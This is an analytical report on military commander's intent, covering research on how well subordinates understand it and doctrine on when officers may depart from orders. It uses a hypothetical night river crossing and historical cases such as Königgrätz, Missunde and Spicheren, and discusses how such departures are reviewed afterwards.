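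The ranks also don't show how much a commander prefers one option to another. He may find his first and second choices almost equally good, or he may find the second barely tolerable. The ranks don't show his reasons either, so two officers may agree because they went to the same school, even if neither understood the intent. With only five options, a subordinate who ranked them at random would score 0.8 or better about one time in fifteen. The researcher also supplies the list, whereas an officer whose bridge has been destroyed has to think of using the ford himself.

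*Commander's Intent and Distributed Collaborating Teams* gave teams in a gaming environment one of two intent statements, only one of which contained an authoritative expression of the goal. The researchers expected that version to be easier to remember, which would help team members form the same picture of the task and coordinate without instructions. Teams that received it did significantly better on measures of team process. This supports stating the goal firmly, but those measures can't show whether team members understood what the commander wanted, because a team can work together smoothly even if its members all misread the intent in the same way.

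### Asking questions about the intent

A more direct check is to give subordinates statements about the intent and ask which are true. Farrell did this in the multinational headquarters where briefings had been one-way, using 24 questions he wrote in consultation with the commander. The staff answered about 70 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and rated their confidence at about 5 on a 7-point scale.

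The questions mostly covered the commander's explicit intent, which Farrell distinguished from the implicit expectations behind it. A commander who says "capture the hill" may also expect his troops to do so with little damage, but may never tell them this. Farrell thought future studies needed a better way to test understanding of implicit intent.

He also asked the groups within the headquarters to rate how consistent each other's actions were with their own and with the commander's intent. The commander's group often gave high ratings, while the operations staff often gave ratings of 50 per cent or lower. The people around the commander may therefore struggle to notice when his intent has not been understood, and the commander would learn more by asking further down.

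Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, tried a similar test during a peace-enforcement exercise with mostly Singaporean officers and a few Americans. One true statement in the test was that sharing information with aid organisations fitted the commander's intent to avoid civilian casualties. The exercise ran twice. Participants in the first run had email, text chat, a shared drive and face-to-face meetings. Those in the second had better software, with video conferencing, internet calls and shared maps, and the researchers expected them to do better.

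They did worse. The researchers scored how well each person could tell true statements from false ones, with zero meaning no ability. The average score was 1.35 in the first run and 0.49 in the second. For someone with no bias towards either answer, those scores correspond to getting about 75 and 60 per cent of the statements right.

Any of several other differences between the runs could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that meetings work better than software. The runs had different commanders, and the first commander made one officer solely responsible for ensuring that everyone understood the intent. About two thirds of the first group had served in peacekeeping or similar operations, compared with fewer than one in five of those who answered in the second.

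Confidence ratings did not differ significantly between the runs, so the group that understood less felt about as sure as the group that understood more. A commander who asks "Is that clear?" and gets a firm yes therefore learns very little about whether his subordinates have understood.

### Practising for a plan that fails

Shattuck turned his study into a training method that a battalion or brigade could run with a video camera and a television. First, as usual, the commander briefs his order and his subordinates brief back theirs. The executive officer (the commander's deputy) then writes three to five situation reports. In each one, the mission has become impossible or has succeeded unexpectedly, but the commander's intent still applies.

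The commander goes through the reports on camera, reasoning aloud about what he would expect from each subordinate. The subordinates do the same separately, and then everyone watches the recordings together. Besides comparing the answers, the executive officer has to look for different understandings of doctrine, different attitudes to uncertainty, and too much reliance on written orders. He also has to look for officers who value their own freedom too much over coordination, or the reverse. If the unit kept the recordings, a later reviewer could also see what the commander wanted before he knew how the operation had turned out.

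All four battalion commanders in the study said they had learned a great deal from it. Shattuck predicted that the method would dramatically improve units with a healthy command climate, but he reported no trial that measured such improvement.

In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) later tested a simpler version of the idea. They designed a folding pocket card that guides a leader through a scenario, a series of "what if" changes to it, and a discussion of each answer. In interviews, they had noticed that many company commanders asked one "what if" after another without discussing why an answer did or did not fit their intent. The card prompts the leader to take one at a time and ask for the reasoning behind each response.

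In the trial, 166 soldiers in 49 teams discussed a tactical scenario and a social one for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, the subordinates' answers about the leader's intent were significantly closer to the leader's own, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about what he wanted. They rated the exercise's usefulness at 3.73 out of 5.

These results are encouraging but do not establish that the card caused the improvement. The trial had no control group, so an hour of ordinary conversation might have produced the same improvement, and people may answer a questionnaire differently the second time. Some teams were made up of captains grouped at random, with one playing the company commander, and they had more to learn about each other than a company that had trained together for a year. The researchers also did not observe the teams in a later exercise to see whether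 they acted on what they had learned.

A brigade commander could apply the same idea to the bridge order in a few minutes. He might ask the battalion commander what he would do if, at 0330, the enemy had destroyed the bridge, the radio was dead, and scouts had found a ford upstream that would carry tanks. If the battalion commander answers that he would hold the near bank and wait, the brigade commander can ask why. The battalion commander may think his task covers only the bridge, in which case he has not understood the intent. Or he may believe engineers are already bringing a replacement bridge, and the order needs to state that they are not.

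The commander might then ask what the battalion commander would do if his battalion took the bridge at 0200, two hours early, and met no resistance. The battalion commander could answer that he would advance to the ridge, which is within his limits. The commander may have wanted him to stay on the ground overlooking the crossing until the tanks were over. A confirmation brief could have missed this disagreement, because the order didn't cover what to do if the battalion took the bridge early.

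## Deciding when to depart from an order

Suppose the battalion commander reaches the river at 0330 and finds the bridge destroyed. His radio is dead, and there is a usable ford upstream, but his only order names the bridge.

A subordinate who is considering departing from an order has six questions to answer. Does the order still fit the situation? Can he reach his superior in time? Would the new action further the higher commander's intent? Does its benefit outweigh the harm to coordination? Is it within his limits? When must he report it? These questions come from the German drill regulations of 1906, the American field manual of 1941 and the U.S. Army's manual of 2019, although none lists them in this form.

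### Three forms of initiative

An officer needs more justification the further he moves from his order. Sonnenberger distinguishes three forms of initiative in German practice by what still binds the officer. This report adds the examples from the river.

| Form of initiative | What the officer decides for himself | Condition | Example at the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the mission | The method | None | He sends boats across to attack the bridge from both banks |
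| Within the higher commander's intent | The task as well | A fundamental change in the situation | He leaves the ruined bridge and opens the ford |
| Within his professional assessment | Whether to follow the intent at all | Not specified | He breaks off a hopeless attack to save the battalion |

Choosing a method is not a departure. Most of the doctrine on departures concerns officers who change the task but keep to the intent.

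Sonnenberger describes two situations in which an officer might go beyond the intent. The officer may find an opportunity that his superior could not have imagined when writing it, or he may see that continuing would lose far more lives than the attack is worth to the wider operation, or leave his unit unable to fight as an organised body. German doctrine does not codify going beyond the intent. Sonnenberger derives it from the rule on fundamental change. His table lists no conditions for it, but he says in the text that the matter must be urgent and the superior out of reach. He finds no equivalent in American doctrine, but thinks the wording there may be abstract enough to allow one.

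This form is the hardest to control, because the officer sets aside the intent by which he would otherwise be judged. In the winter of 1941–42, General Count Sponeck gave up the Kerch peninsula in Crimea against orders. A court martial tried him, but the post-war German air force praised him for putting his conscience and his responsibility for his soldiers above unconditional obedience.

### Does the order still fit?

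The U.S. Army expects an officer to follow an order until he realises that it no longer suits the situation. An opportunity can justify departing from the order if it offers a better chance of success than the original plan.

The German test is stricter. A fundamental change has occurred when the conditions or assumptions behind the mission no longer exist. The officer tests this by asking whether his commander would have given him the same mission had the commander known how the situation would develop. At the river the answer is no, since nobody would order a battalion to seize a bridge that isn't there. But suppose the bridge is standing and two enemy companies are defending it, where the brigade expected one. The attack will bring heavier losses, but the brigade commander knew the battalion might meet resistance and would probably still want the bridge, so the order still fits the situation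 even though it is harder to carry out.

The weakness of the test is that the officer has to guess what his commander knew. An order that looks pointless from the riverbank may make sense at brigade headquarters. If the attack on the bridge was a feint to draw the enemy away from another crossing, the brigade commander might want the battalion to keep firing at the far bank even if the bridge was gone.

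The War Department's *FM 100-5, Operations* (1941), in its chapter *The Exercise of Command*, does not allow a subordinate to disregard orders because of "a mere probability of having a better knowledge of the situation" than his superior. In practice, he should be able to point to a fact his superior did not have, such as a ruined bridge. If both men had the same facts, he has no grounds to depart from the order just because he would have decided differently.

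The German regulations of 1906 made it a duty to change or disobey an order if events had made it obsolete or if its author lacked "the ability properly to direct execution", in Sonnenberger's translation. That phrase presumably refers to a commander too far away to see what is happening, because if it meant incompetence, any officer who thought his general a fool could have claimed a duty to disobey him.

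### Can he reach his superior in time?

Urgency is the main consideration in American doctrine. A subordinate who has time should consult his commander first, but he must depart from his orders if he can't make contact, or if an opportunity will disappear before he gets an answer. The German rule on fundamental change also requires an officer to ask for a decision if he can get one in time, however much the situation has changed.

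At the river, the battalion commander can work out how long he can wait. A crossing has to open by 0600 for all the armour to get over before the enemy reserve arrives. If his men need 90 minutes to reach the ford and secure it, they must leave by 0430. It is now 0330, so he can wait an hour. A runner needs 40 minutes to reach brigade headquarters and 40 to return, so an answer would arrive at 0450 at the earliest, which is too late. With a working radio, he could get an answer in minutes and should ask for one.

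He can send the runner to ask and start for the ford without waiting for an answer, because he can still turn back if the brigade commander objects. He should be slower to take steps he can't undo, such as sending his only engineers across the river.

Ryan thinks officers probably use initiative more often when the radio is working than when it has failed. In one of his examples, a force on its way to break through an obstacle meets a large enemy unit on its flank. Everyone can still talk to the commander, but the units have to react before he can assess the situation, and what they do in the first few minutes will shape the next eight to twelve hours. So even with a working radio, a subordinate needs to know whether the commander's decision will arrive in time to be useful.

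Good communications can also make commanders less used to deciding for themselves. The German Army's 1908 field service regulations, *Felddienst Ordnung*, warned that using technical means of communication too often, especially during an engagement, tended to impair the self-reliance of junior commanders.

### Does the action help the operation as a whole?

Under the 1941 manual, American officers were to judge their own decisions by one criterion, whether the decision would "further the intentions of the higher commander". The 2019 manual keeps this criterion and adds a second consideration, whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the overall operation.

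An officer can usually judge the benefit of departing from an order more easily than the harm to other units. He can see the ford, but he can't see the artillery battery that has prepared its fire around the bridge, or the neighbouring battalion that is counting on him to protect its flank. Ryan, drawing on the management writer Peter Senge, warns that committed local decision-makers don't always decide wisely, because they often fail to see how their actions affect people elsewhere. Before he leaves for the ford, the battalion commander should ask who is relying on him to be at the bridge. He may decide to leave a company there.

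Whether to depart from an order depends heavily on how closely the units have to work together. The U.S. Army's model of initiative is the parachute assault on Sicily on the night of 9–10 July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered about 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Instead of spending hours trying to regroup, small parties attacked whatever enemy they found nearby, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. The Army took this account from a popular article, and it may be too favorable to the paratroopers. But their choice was sound. They were there to shield the troops landing from the sea, which they could do by causing confusion almost anywhere inland, and the wind had already destroyed the coordination that independent action might have upset. A battalion that departed from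 its orders during a timed river crossing could disrupt much more.

### Is it within his limits, and when must he report?

An action can pass all these tests and still be forbidden. Suppose the battalion has opened the ford and the enemy flees over the ridge. Chasing them might well keep the reserve away from the crossing, and the battalion commander may be unable to reach anyone for permission. He still has to stop at the ridge, because the brigade commander foresaw that he might lose contact and ordered him to act within the limits if he did.

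German law also requires soldiers to refuse an order if carrying it out would be a crime. Sonnenberger does not count this refusal as initiative, because the soldier is following a legal rule and has no discretion.

The duty to report a departure has changed very little since 1906. The 1941 manual called for the report "as early as practicable", and the 2019 manual keeps the duty. At the river, the runner should leave before the battalion does. He should report that the bridge is down, where the ford is, and when the battalion expects to open it, so that the brigade can redirect its tanks.

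General Hermann von François neglected his duty to report a departure from orders in East Prussia in August 1914. His army commander had ordered him to defend Königsberg, but he attacked the Russian First Army at the border without telling headquarters first. Headquarters learned of the battle when his artillery asked for more ammunition, so he evidently could have sent a message. He won, and nobody punished him. If he had lost, his superiors would have been planning the defence of the province around a corps that could no longer fight.

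### Bonin and Alvensleben at Königgrätz

Late on 2 July 1866, the Prussian First Army found Austrian forces near Königgrätz in Bohemia. Its commander planned to attack in the morning and asked the neighbouring Second Army for help. At royal headquarters, Moltke concluded that the whole Austrian army was there and that First Army could not beat it alone. First Army would therefore hold the Austrians from the front while Second Army struck their right flank.

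An aide carried the decision through the night. On the way he informed General Albert von Bonin, who commanded Second Army's I Corps, by letter. The letter allowed Bonin to assemble his troops and advance before his direct superior sent orders, but Bonin decided to wait. The aide reached army headquarters at 0400, but Bonin's leading troops did not move until 0930.

Constantin von Alvensleben, a commander in the Prussian Guard, marched towards the gunfire without waiting for orders. Around noon, he helped relieve the Prussians fighting in a wood called the Swiepwald, who were close to defeat. Bonin's vanguard arrived just in time to contain an attack by the Austrian reserve. The king gave Alvensleben the Pour le Mérite, Prussia's highest decoration for bravery, and the General Staff later published an account of the two men's conduct as a lesson in initiative.

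The king's headquarters had given Bonin permission to go, so he would not have been departing from an order by going. He also knew the plan and his army's part in it. The best argument for waiting was that his army commander had to bring several corps to the same battlefield and might have wanted I Corps on another road. That was a reason to send a messenger and ask, but it hardly justified losing more than five hours.

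Alvensleben took less of a risk than his boldness suggests. The plan already required Second Army to join the battle, so he was unlikely to be needed elsewhere. The German instructions for commanders of large units later made a similar distinction in their 1910 edition. Smaller units were still to march towards the guns as a rule, but higher commanders first had to consider how their decisions would affect the overall aim.

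The case is weak evidence that acting is usually better than waiting. Prussia won the battle, and the General Staff picked its examples to encourage initiative. Sonnenberger points out that nobody knows how many subordinates misjudged the situation or misunderstood the intent for each one whose initiative became a model.

### Why armies prefer error to inaction

An officer in Bonin's position has a personal reason to wait. If he follows an outdated order and things go badly, he can blame the order, but under the 1906 regulations he is fully responsible for the result if he departs from it. A cautious man may therefore do nothing even when he believes acting would be better for the army.

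The rule that inaction deserves harsher judgment than error is meant to change that calculation. It appeared in the 1906 regulations, and the German Army repeated it in 1908 for everyone from the highest commander to the youngest soldier. The American manual of 1941 has almost the same sentence, with "the lowest private" in place of the youngest soldier. The Americans very probably took it from the Germans. Four American officers attended the German staff college between 1935 and 1939, and the foreword to *FMFRP 12-11*, an American summary of what the college taught, calls the main German tactical manual "so very similar" to FM 100-5.

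The rule encourages initiative in officers like those in Shattuck's study who would not leave their assigned mission. But it depends on what counts as inaction. Suppose the battalion has opened the crossing and is holding the ground above it while the tanks drive over. If it lets a beaten enemy company escape, it may look passive even though it is doing what the brigade needs. A commander who fears a reprimand for neglecting an opportunity may set off in pursuit and leave the crossing exposed. He can then call the pursuit an error of judgment, which the rule treats more leniently.

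The German wording protects the officer in fewer cases. In the British translation of 1908, the lesser fault is an error in choosing the means, which suggests that the officer was at least pursuing the right end. The American phrase "error of judgment in the action taken" could also cover an officer who pursued the wrong end.

The Prussian General Staff went further and praised action for its own sake. On 2 February 1864, during the war with Denmark, Prince Friedrich Karl's corps had orders to secure a narrow neck of land. It got there by 0900, so he pressed on and attacked the fortified town of Missunde, an objective for the next day. The attack failed and cost nearly 200 casualties. Moltke had written beforehand that a river crossing there would be very difficult. The General Staff's published study still commended the prince's independent decision and his "enterprising spirit". Officers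 who learned from such examples could easily conclude that attacking was always safer for their careers than waiting. In 1870, an army commander's unauthorised advance to Spicheren spoiled Moltke's plan to encircle the French.

*The Exercise of Command* follows its rule on inaction and its criterion of the higher commander's intentions immediately with a warning about a "mere probability" of knowing better, and adds that any independence must conform to the general plan. The U.S. Army quotes the rule and the criterion at the head of its 2019 section on disciplined initiative but leaves out the warning. A few paragraphs later, it reminds subordinates that they are not independent actors, but an officer who remembers only the quotation will remember the encouragement to act and not the limits on it.

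### Acting when in doubt

The 2019 manual has a second rule in favour of action. A subordinate who is unsure whether to contact his commander or depart from his orders to seize a fleeting opportunity should act, provided he can do so within the intent. This prevents a common delay, in which an officer keeps calling headquarters while the enemy closes the gap he wanted to use.

Under the rule, an officer who is unsure whether to stop and ask should act, provided the action serves the commander's intent. The rule does not help him when he is unsure whether the action meets that condition, so it is a mistake to read it as "if in doubt, act."

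Even an officer who understands his commander's intent must judge alone, in the moment, whether an opportunity is fleeting and whether the intent covers it. If he badly wants to attack, he may convince himself of both. He may be most tempted to do so when he suspects that his commander would refuse, because calling to ask would rule out the attack. But if he expects a refusal, that is evidence that the attack lies outside the intent, and he should treat it as a reason to call.

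A subordinate who departs from an order also needs some knowledge of the likely outcome. The 1941 manual described delaying in an emergency for lack of information as poor leadership, and it told commanders to take calculated risks. The 2019 manual also accepts risk but tells commanders to avoid gambles, which it defines as risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome.

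Suppose the bridge was intact after all, and the battalion took it at 0200 without a fight. Scouts report enemy trucks leaving a village just short of the ridge, and the battalion commander cannot get through to brigade. The trucks will soon be gone, and the village is within his limits. If he can send one company after them and still hold the ground above the crossing, under the rule he should send it. If he would need the whole battalion, he should let the trucks escape, because pursuing them would mean abandoning a task his commander named as essential.

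## Judging a departure afterwards

A reviewer who uses the intent as a baseline for judging the battalion commander's night at the river starts from the order and considers the result last. The battalion commander did not know the result when he had to decide, and a reviewer who does know it may be tempted to work backwards from it.

### From the order to the result

The reviewer needs the latest version of the purpose and limits that had reached the officer when he acted. If the brigade commander lifted the ban at 0230 on passing the ridge but his message never reached the battalion, the ban still applied to it. A company commander is judged against the battalion's order, so the reviewer has to check whether the battalion passed on the brigade's purpose. Notes from the confirmation brief and backbrief also help, because they show how the commander and his subordinate understood the order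 before either had a decision to defend.

Next, the reviewer reconstructs what the officer knew: the reports he had, what he could see, whether his radio worked and how much time was left. He also asks what the officer could easily have found out, such as whether the ford would carry tanks. He leaves out anything the officer could not have learned. For example, an officer with a dead radio could not have known that a neighbouring battalion had captured another bridge at 0300, making the ford unnecessary.

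Once those facts are settled, the reviewer asks whether the superior would have approved the action had he known what the officer knew. This is the fundamental-change test applied in retrospect. The reviewer can judge by what the superior would actually have wanted or by what the officer had good reason to think he wanted, and the two versions can give different answers. If the brigade commander privately cared most about keeping the battalion intact, but wrote that the tanks must cross on time, an officer who lost many men opening the ford followed the order as written. The second version is fairer to the officer. If the two answers differ, the commander probably explained his intent badly.

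The reviewer needs to check reporting separately, because an officer can depart from an order for good reasons and still endanger other units by telling nobody. The reviewer looks at when and how the officer tried to report, and whether he told the whole truth. If he had a working radio and did not use it, he may have expected his superior to refuse permission.

The reviewer should consider the result last, mainly as a clue to how the officer made the decision. If the ford gives way under the third tank, the reviewer should find out whether anyone tested the riverbed. If engineers tested it properly and found it firm, the officer was unlucky. If nobody tested it and every tank crossed safely, he was careless but lucky, rather like the company commanders in Shattuck's study who reached the expected answer by misreading the situation.

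### What reviews and investigations can decide

The least formal instrument is the after-action review. The U.S. Army Combined Arms Center's *Leaders guide to After Action Reviews* (2013) defines it as a professional discussion in which soldiers discover for themselves what happened and work out how to do better. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Leaders Guide to AAR* (2023), they begin with what was supposed to happen, referring to the commander's intent. Afterwards the unit may retrain, revise its standing procedures or share the lessons with others, as the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* describes. After the river crossing, for example, a battalion might decide that engineers should always travel with its leading company. The review is a poor place to assign blame, because people who expect punishment will say less.

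A commander can order an investigation to judge a departure afterwards. The U.S. Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016) provides for three kinds. In a preliminary inquiry, the commander or an officer he appoints finds out how serious the problem is and whether to investigate further. In an administrative investigation, an investigating officer gathers evidence under informal rules. A board of officers is more formal, and an officer the commander names as a respondent can have a lawyer and challenge the board's members. All three establish facts, and investigators may recommend action, but none can convict anyone of a crime.

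Bracknell's *The Army's 'New' Investigative Standards Are Not New at All* (2025) reports that the Army revised this regulation on 22 June 2025. Task & Purpose's *Army will look for false accusations, consider 'credibility' in misconduct cases* (2025) reported that officials who receive a complaint now first assess whether they have enough credible information to justify further fact-finding. The changes it described mostly concern complaints of misconduct such as harassment, though some of the 2016 rules on investigations may also have changed.

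Under the 2016 edition, more evidence must support a finding than the opposite conclusion. If the evidence could reasonably support either, the investigator should explain why he chose one. The commander who appointed him then usually decides what to do. The commander need not follow the investigator's findings or recommendations, and may change or add to the findings as long as the changes are consistent with the evidence in the report.

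If a commander plans adverse administrative action based on the investigation, he normally has to notify the officer in writing, show him the evidence, give him at least ten days to reply and consider his response. But a commander can take such action, including relieving an officer of his post, without an investigation. In some cases the officer can ask for reconsideration, usually within a year, if new evidence emerges, such as a runner's lost message.

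An investigator normally needs permission to go beyond the questions in his letter of appointment, so those questions largely determine what he learns. If the only question is whether the battalion crossed the ridge, he can answer yes and learn almost nothing about the decision. The letter should also include questions about what the battalion commander knew, whom he tried to reach and what he thought his superior wanted.

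### Four departures at the river

Suppose the leading company reaches the river at 0330, finds the bridge destroyed and cannot raise anyone by radio. Its captain knows why the brigade wants to cross. He sends a runner to report, has an engineer test a ford upstream, and secures it by 0515. The armour needs a crossing by 0600. He has not taken the bridge named in his order, but his superior would almost certainly have approved, because he has opened a crossing for the tanks in time and stayed within the limits he was given.

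The captain's decision would have been just as good if an unexpected attack by an enemy patrol at the ford had delayed him until 0700. It would have been worse if he had chosen a ford he knew was too soft for tanks, because his men could have crossed but the brigade could not. A reviewer might still criticise him for leaving nobody at the bridge to redirect the armour, which is a useful point for an after-action review but hardly a reason to punish him.

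In another version of the night, the battalion takes the bridge intact at 0200 and chases the fleeing enemy over the ridge. It destroys a battery of enemy guns, and its own side's artillery doesn't hit it. The battalion commander argues that the pursuit protected the crossing. But the order forbade going over the ridge even if he lost contact, so the reviewer hardly needs to guess what the brigade commander would have wanted. The battalion commander also had no way to know that his own side's shells would miss him. If he took the troops who should have held the ground above the crossing, he neglected a key task as well.

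The brigade commander may be glad about the guns and respond mildly, but he should still record that the battalion broke a limit. Otherwise, other officers will conclude that they can ignore the next one if they expect to win. The company commanders who followed the battalion over the ridge did nothing wrong by obeying if nobody had told them about the restriction.

An error is harder to notice when a company stays at a ruined bridge, because its captain has not departed from his order. Suppose he learns at 0345 that the ford is open and undefended, but he digs in on the near bank and waits until 0700 for instructions. He should still be judged against the intent. If he knew that the brigade needed a crossing for tanks, he should have moved, and under the German and American rules his inaction would be a worse fault than a mistaken attempt to help. If he also sent no report, he left the tanks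 driving towards the ruined bridge.

There are two possible excuses to investigate. The battalion may have told him to seize the bridge without explaining why, in which case the battalion commander bears much of the blame. Or someone may have told him that engineers were bringing a replacement bridge, which would make it reasonable to guard the site. It does not help him that another company happened to open the ford and the tanks crossed on time.

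In the last and most serious case, the battalion holds the bridge at 0500 and the first tanks are crossing when enemy infantry gather in the town to retake it. The battalion commander fires mortars into the town, and the attack fails. He argues, perhaps correctly, that the brigade would otherwise have lost its crossing. But the order banned artillery and mortar fire into the town without exception. If his radio worked, he could have asked the brigade commander to lift the ban. If it did not, he had to defend the bridge by other means, such as putting a company between it and the town.

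The brigade commander may say afterwards that he would have agreed to the shelling. That might justify a lighter response to the breach of his order, since he had the authority to lift the ban. The shelling would still have been unauthorised, and his statement has no bearing on whether it was lawful.

### The verdict on Missunde

The Prussian General Staff tried to judge a decision apart from its result when it assessed Prince Friedrich Karl's failed 1864 attack on Missunde. The prince attacked a day early instead of stopping to secure the neck of land named in his orders. Sonnenberger writes that he did so because stopping would have meant guarding the neck in two directions, because he thought the Danes might withdraw if surprised, and because a crossing would have let him envelop the Danish forces further west.

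He was clearly pursuing something his superiors wanted, because they already planned to cross the river at either Missunde or Arnis, further east. He also had some reason to hurry, since he would have lost surprise by waiting. The General Staff was right not to condemn him merely because the attack failed. The army crossed at Arnis four days later.

The General Staff's praise for the prince is harder to accept. It credited him with a "correct appreciation of conditions", but Moltke had described a crossing there as very difficult in essays dating back to December 1862, and he later called it impossible. A reviewer would want to know whether the prince had seen those essays. If he had, he needed a good reason to think surprise would overcome the difficulties. If he had not, the reviewer should ask why nobody had shown them to the general who might have to cross there.

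The published case was a lesson for other officers, and criticising a prince in it would have been awkward. Sonnenberger concludes that the General Staff wanted officers to act without fearing judgment in hindsight. That aim is understandable, but praising every bold decision is no better than praising every successful one. Even with the result set aside, the General Staff still had to examine whether what the prince knew at the time supported his choice.

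### Hindsight and leniency towards success

Experiments suggest that people find it hard to ignore results when judging a decision, even when they have no good reason to consider them. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles and their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated his thinking as better when the result was good. Those who were asked said they should not consider results, but they did so anyway.

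Officers also let outcomes affect how they judge decisions. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, gave officers in the Israel Defense Forces four versions of one military case. The decision maker obeyed his orders in two of them and disobeyed in the other two to do something appropriate. One decision of each kind succeeded and one failed. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified and better reasoned, even when only the outcome differed. Their expectations about how an officer in that role should act also affected their judgments.

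A clear baseline may not cure this bias. Lipshitz and Barak (1995), in *Hindsight wisdom: outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, found that failures influenced officers' judgments more than successes did. They also expected results to matter less when the norms for the decision were clear, but confirmed this only for what the officers themselves would choose to do after learning the outcome, not for their judgments of the decision or the person who made it. A norm in an experiment is not the same as a commander's intent, but the finding suggests that the result can sway a reviewer even when the order was clear.

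Success also makes a review less likely. Ellis (2005) cites psychological research showing that people rarely ask why they succeeded when they expected to. An army may therefore investigate a failed departure from orders but never review a successful one.

The simplest remedy is to review successful departures as well as failed ones. A commander can also give the order, the messages and the map to an officer from another unit who doesn't know the result, and ask him to judge the decision. If the result is already common knowledge, the reviewer can instead write down his conclusions about the decision before he considers the result, then ask himself whether he would change them if the result had been the opposite. He may not answer honestly, but someone else can check his reasoning.

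Judging a departure by its results has some merit. Armies exist to win, results are often easier to establish than what an officer was thinking, and officers who expect to answer for failure will try hard to avoid it. Results over many operations also reveal something about an officer's ability that plausible explanations may hide, but a single night at a river is too small a sample for that. If only the result counts, an officer also has an incentive to break a limit when he thinks he can win and to wait for orders when he thinks he may lose.

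### When the intent itself is in dispute

A reviewer can follow every step and still be unsure whether an officer exceeded his remit or acted in the spirit of it. Sigg found that the line between the two was thin in the German files. Written limits help, because a reviewer can check whether the battalion crossed the ridge, but some cases within the limits will remain uncertain. Under the Army's rule on evidence, the investigator cannot find against the officer if the evidence is evenly balanced. This seems the right way to settle a doubtful case in an army that asks for initiative.

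An officer's behaviour may also reveal his motives. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* reports that Sigg lists ambition, rivalry and resentment of higher authority among the reasons German senior commanders went beyond their orders. An ambitious man can still make a sound decision, so a reviewer should not condemn him for his character. Concealment is better evidence of his motives. General Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, who commanded the Prussian First Army in 1870, tried to protect his independence by hiding the location of his headquarters. The General Staff openly criticised him only for this in its otherwise indulgent study.

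Some purposes, like the order "to destroy the enemy" that German generals used as cover for their own plans, are so broad that they support almost any action. When a purpose would justify both attacking and staying put, the reviewer can't use it to choose between them and has to turn to the key tasks, the end state, the limits and the intents of higher commanders. If these don't settle the matter, the officer shouldn't be punished for choosing a reasonable reading, and the commander who wrote the order should answer for its vagueness. But the officer can't claim that the broad purpose overrode a specific limit.

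Superiors may also change their account of what they wanted. A brigade commander embarrassed by the shelling may recall stressing the town's safety at every briefing, or, if the bridge held, may recall telling everyone to keep it no matter what. He may sincerely believe it. The reviewer can check his memory against the written intent and the notes from the backbrief, and could also check it against the recordings Shattuck proposed, if they were made.

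The 2016 regulation also offers some protection by barring a commander from appointing an investigation if he is likely to be a witness, is biased about the person under investigation, or has a conflict of interest in the result. When the dispute concerns what the brigade commander meant, he is an obvious witness, so someone above him should appoint the investigator. If an appointing commander becomes a witness later, someone else has to decide what to do with the findings. These rules stop the commander who wrote the intent from being its only interpreter, but they don't guarantee fairness, because the division commander may prefer to protect his brigade commander.

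### Unlawful acts and the commander's responsibility

The shelling of the town may have been a crime as well as a breach of the order. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and attacks likely to harm them out of proportion to the military advantage. Enemy infantry preparing an assault can be a lawful target, so whether the battalion commander broke the law depends on who else was in the town, what he knew about them and how he aimed his fire. He could therefore have broken the brigade's ban without committing a crime, or committed a crime even if there had been no ban.

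If the attack was unlawful, the commander's intent cannot excuse it. A commander's intent gives subordinates some of his authority to decide, but he cannot give them authority he lacks. The brigade commander could not lawfully have ordered the attack, so it doesn't matter whether he would have approved. If he says he would have, investigators may need to look into his conduct too. The U.S. Army holds both commanders and subordinates responsible for keeping their decisions lawful. A suspected war crime also calls for criminal investigators, who work under separate regulations, and an administrative investigation must not interfere with theirs.

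The brigade commander remains responsible even for lawful decisions he left to others. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026), commanders are responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". They may delegate authority and hold subordinates responsible for how they use it, but they keep overall responsibility. The battalion commander therefore answers to the brigade commander for crossing the ridge, and the brigade commander answers to the division for the same decision.

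A commander remains responsible even when a subordinate ignores a clear order. This can seem unfair, but he chose how much freedom to give, wrote the intent, decided what to check and supplied the troops and equipment. If responsibility passed down with authority, he could escape blame for a risky decision by leaving it to someone junior. His superiors can therefore ask whether he explained the limit, whether he had reason to doubt the battalion commander, and what he did once he learned of the pursuit, though he is not guilty of everything his subordinates do. The 2016 regulation supports such questions, since under it investigators should also examine training, resources and leadership when relevant.

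Commanders also need to decide how much error they will tolerate and tell their subordinates beforehand. The Army's 2019 manual instructs commanders to back subordinates who make good-faith mistakes in training. It has no equally explicit instruction about mistakes in battle, although it states that subordinates should be able to trust their commander to support their decisions. A captain who has seen his commander defend a sensible decision that failed in an exercise has some reason to expect the same support at the river. If he has seen only successful officers praised, he will probably stay at the bridge.

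## When a stated purpose is read too broadly

A battalion commander chases a beaten enemy over a ridge he is forbidden to pass, then argues that he was protecting the crossing. He is reading his purpose expansively, treating it as permission for something his superior did not authorise and would not have. Senior commanders have done the same with armies and fleets, usually when they had both a general aim of attacking the enemy and a less attractive task.

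### Steinmetz and Spicheren

In early August 1870, three German armies were gathering near the French frontier, and Moltke wanted them to fight together. Prince Friedrich Karl's Second Army would meet the main French force along the river Saar, while General Steinmetz's smaller First Army attacked the French left flank from the north. Second Army was still on its way, so Moltke held First Army back, well north of the river.

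Steinmetz was 73 and had beaten the Austrians in several battles in 1866. He saw no reason to wait, and he complained to the king about giving up ground near the Saar. He knew he was meant to attack the French, and he seems to have taken this as permission to do so as soon as he could reach them. He moved his troops south towards Saarbrücken, directly at the French on the heights of Spicheren and onto roads that Second Army needed.

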